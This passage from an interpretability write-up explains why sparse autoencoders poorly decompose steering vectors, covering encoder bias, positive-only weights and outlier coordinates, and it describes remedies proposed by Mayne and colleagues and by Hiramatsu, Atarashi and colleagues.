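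The encoder's outputs for the steering vector and the zero vector were nearly identical. The strongest feature, number 4888, had an activation of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector. The second strongest had activations of 36.3 and 35.9. Because the steering vector had such a small norm, the encoder's output mostly reflected its bias.

Scaling the vector to a normal length does not fix this. A hidden state is the sum m + c, where m is the part common to all text and c is the rest. For each feature, the encoder computes w · m + w · c + b, and training sets the bias b to roughly cancel w · m. For feature 4888, b is 86.2. Taking a mean difference removes m, so nothing offsets b, and scaling the vector does not restore m. A constant outlier coordinate is part of m, so the subtraction that removes it also makes the steering vector unlike the autoencoder's training data.

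A separate problem is that the autoencoder allows only positive weights. About half of the features active on the contrasting prompts (51.2%) were stronger on the prompts *without* the behavior, so the steering vector should have negative weights on them. The autoencoder assigns them zero instead. It can also activate an unrelated feature that points the opposite way. For example, the steering vector had a negative component along feature 14004, and the autoencoder assigned a positive weight to feature 3517, whose cosine with 14004 is −0.82.

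Mayne and colleagues proposed decomposing the two hidden states separately and subtracting the results, f(h₊) − f(h₋). Both inputs are then ordinary hidden states, and the difference can be negative. However, the result includes the errors from both reconstructions.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) later trained a new autoencoder on differences between hidden states. They pair each token from responses with a concept with a similar token from responses without it, then subtract the two hidden states. Because they don't center the data or give the decoder a bias, every reconstruction is a sum of learned directions alone. They report that a steering vector for unsafe answers contained components related to refusal, and that removing those components changed the model's behavior in a targeted way.

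Training on differences between paired tokens puts steering vectors much closer to the autoencoder's normal range, but outliers can still interfere with the pairing. Hiramatsu and colleagues match tokens by cosine similarity, which a single large coordinate can dominate. In a model with a strong outlier dimension, this method could pair two tokens because they agree in that coordinate, and their difference would then mix the concept with unrelated differences in content. Standardizing the coordinates before matching, while still training on the original differences, would reduce this risk.
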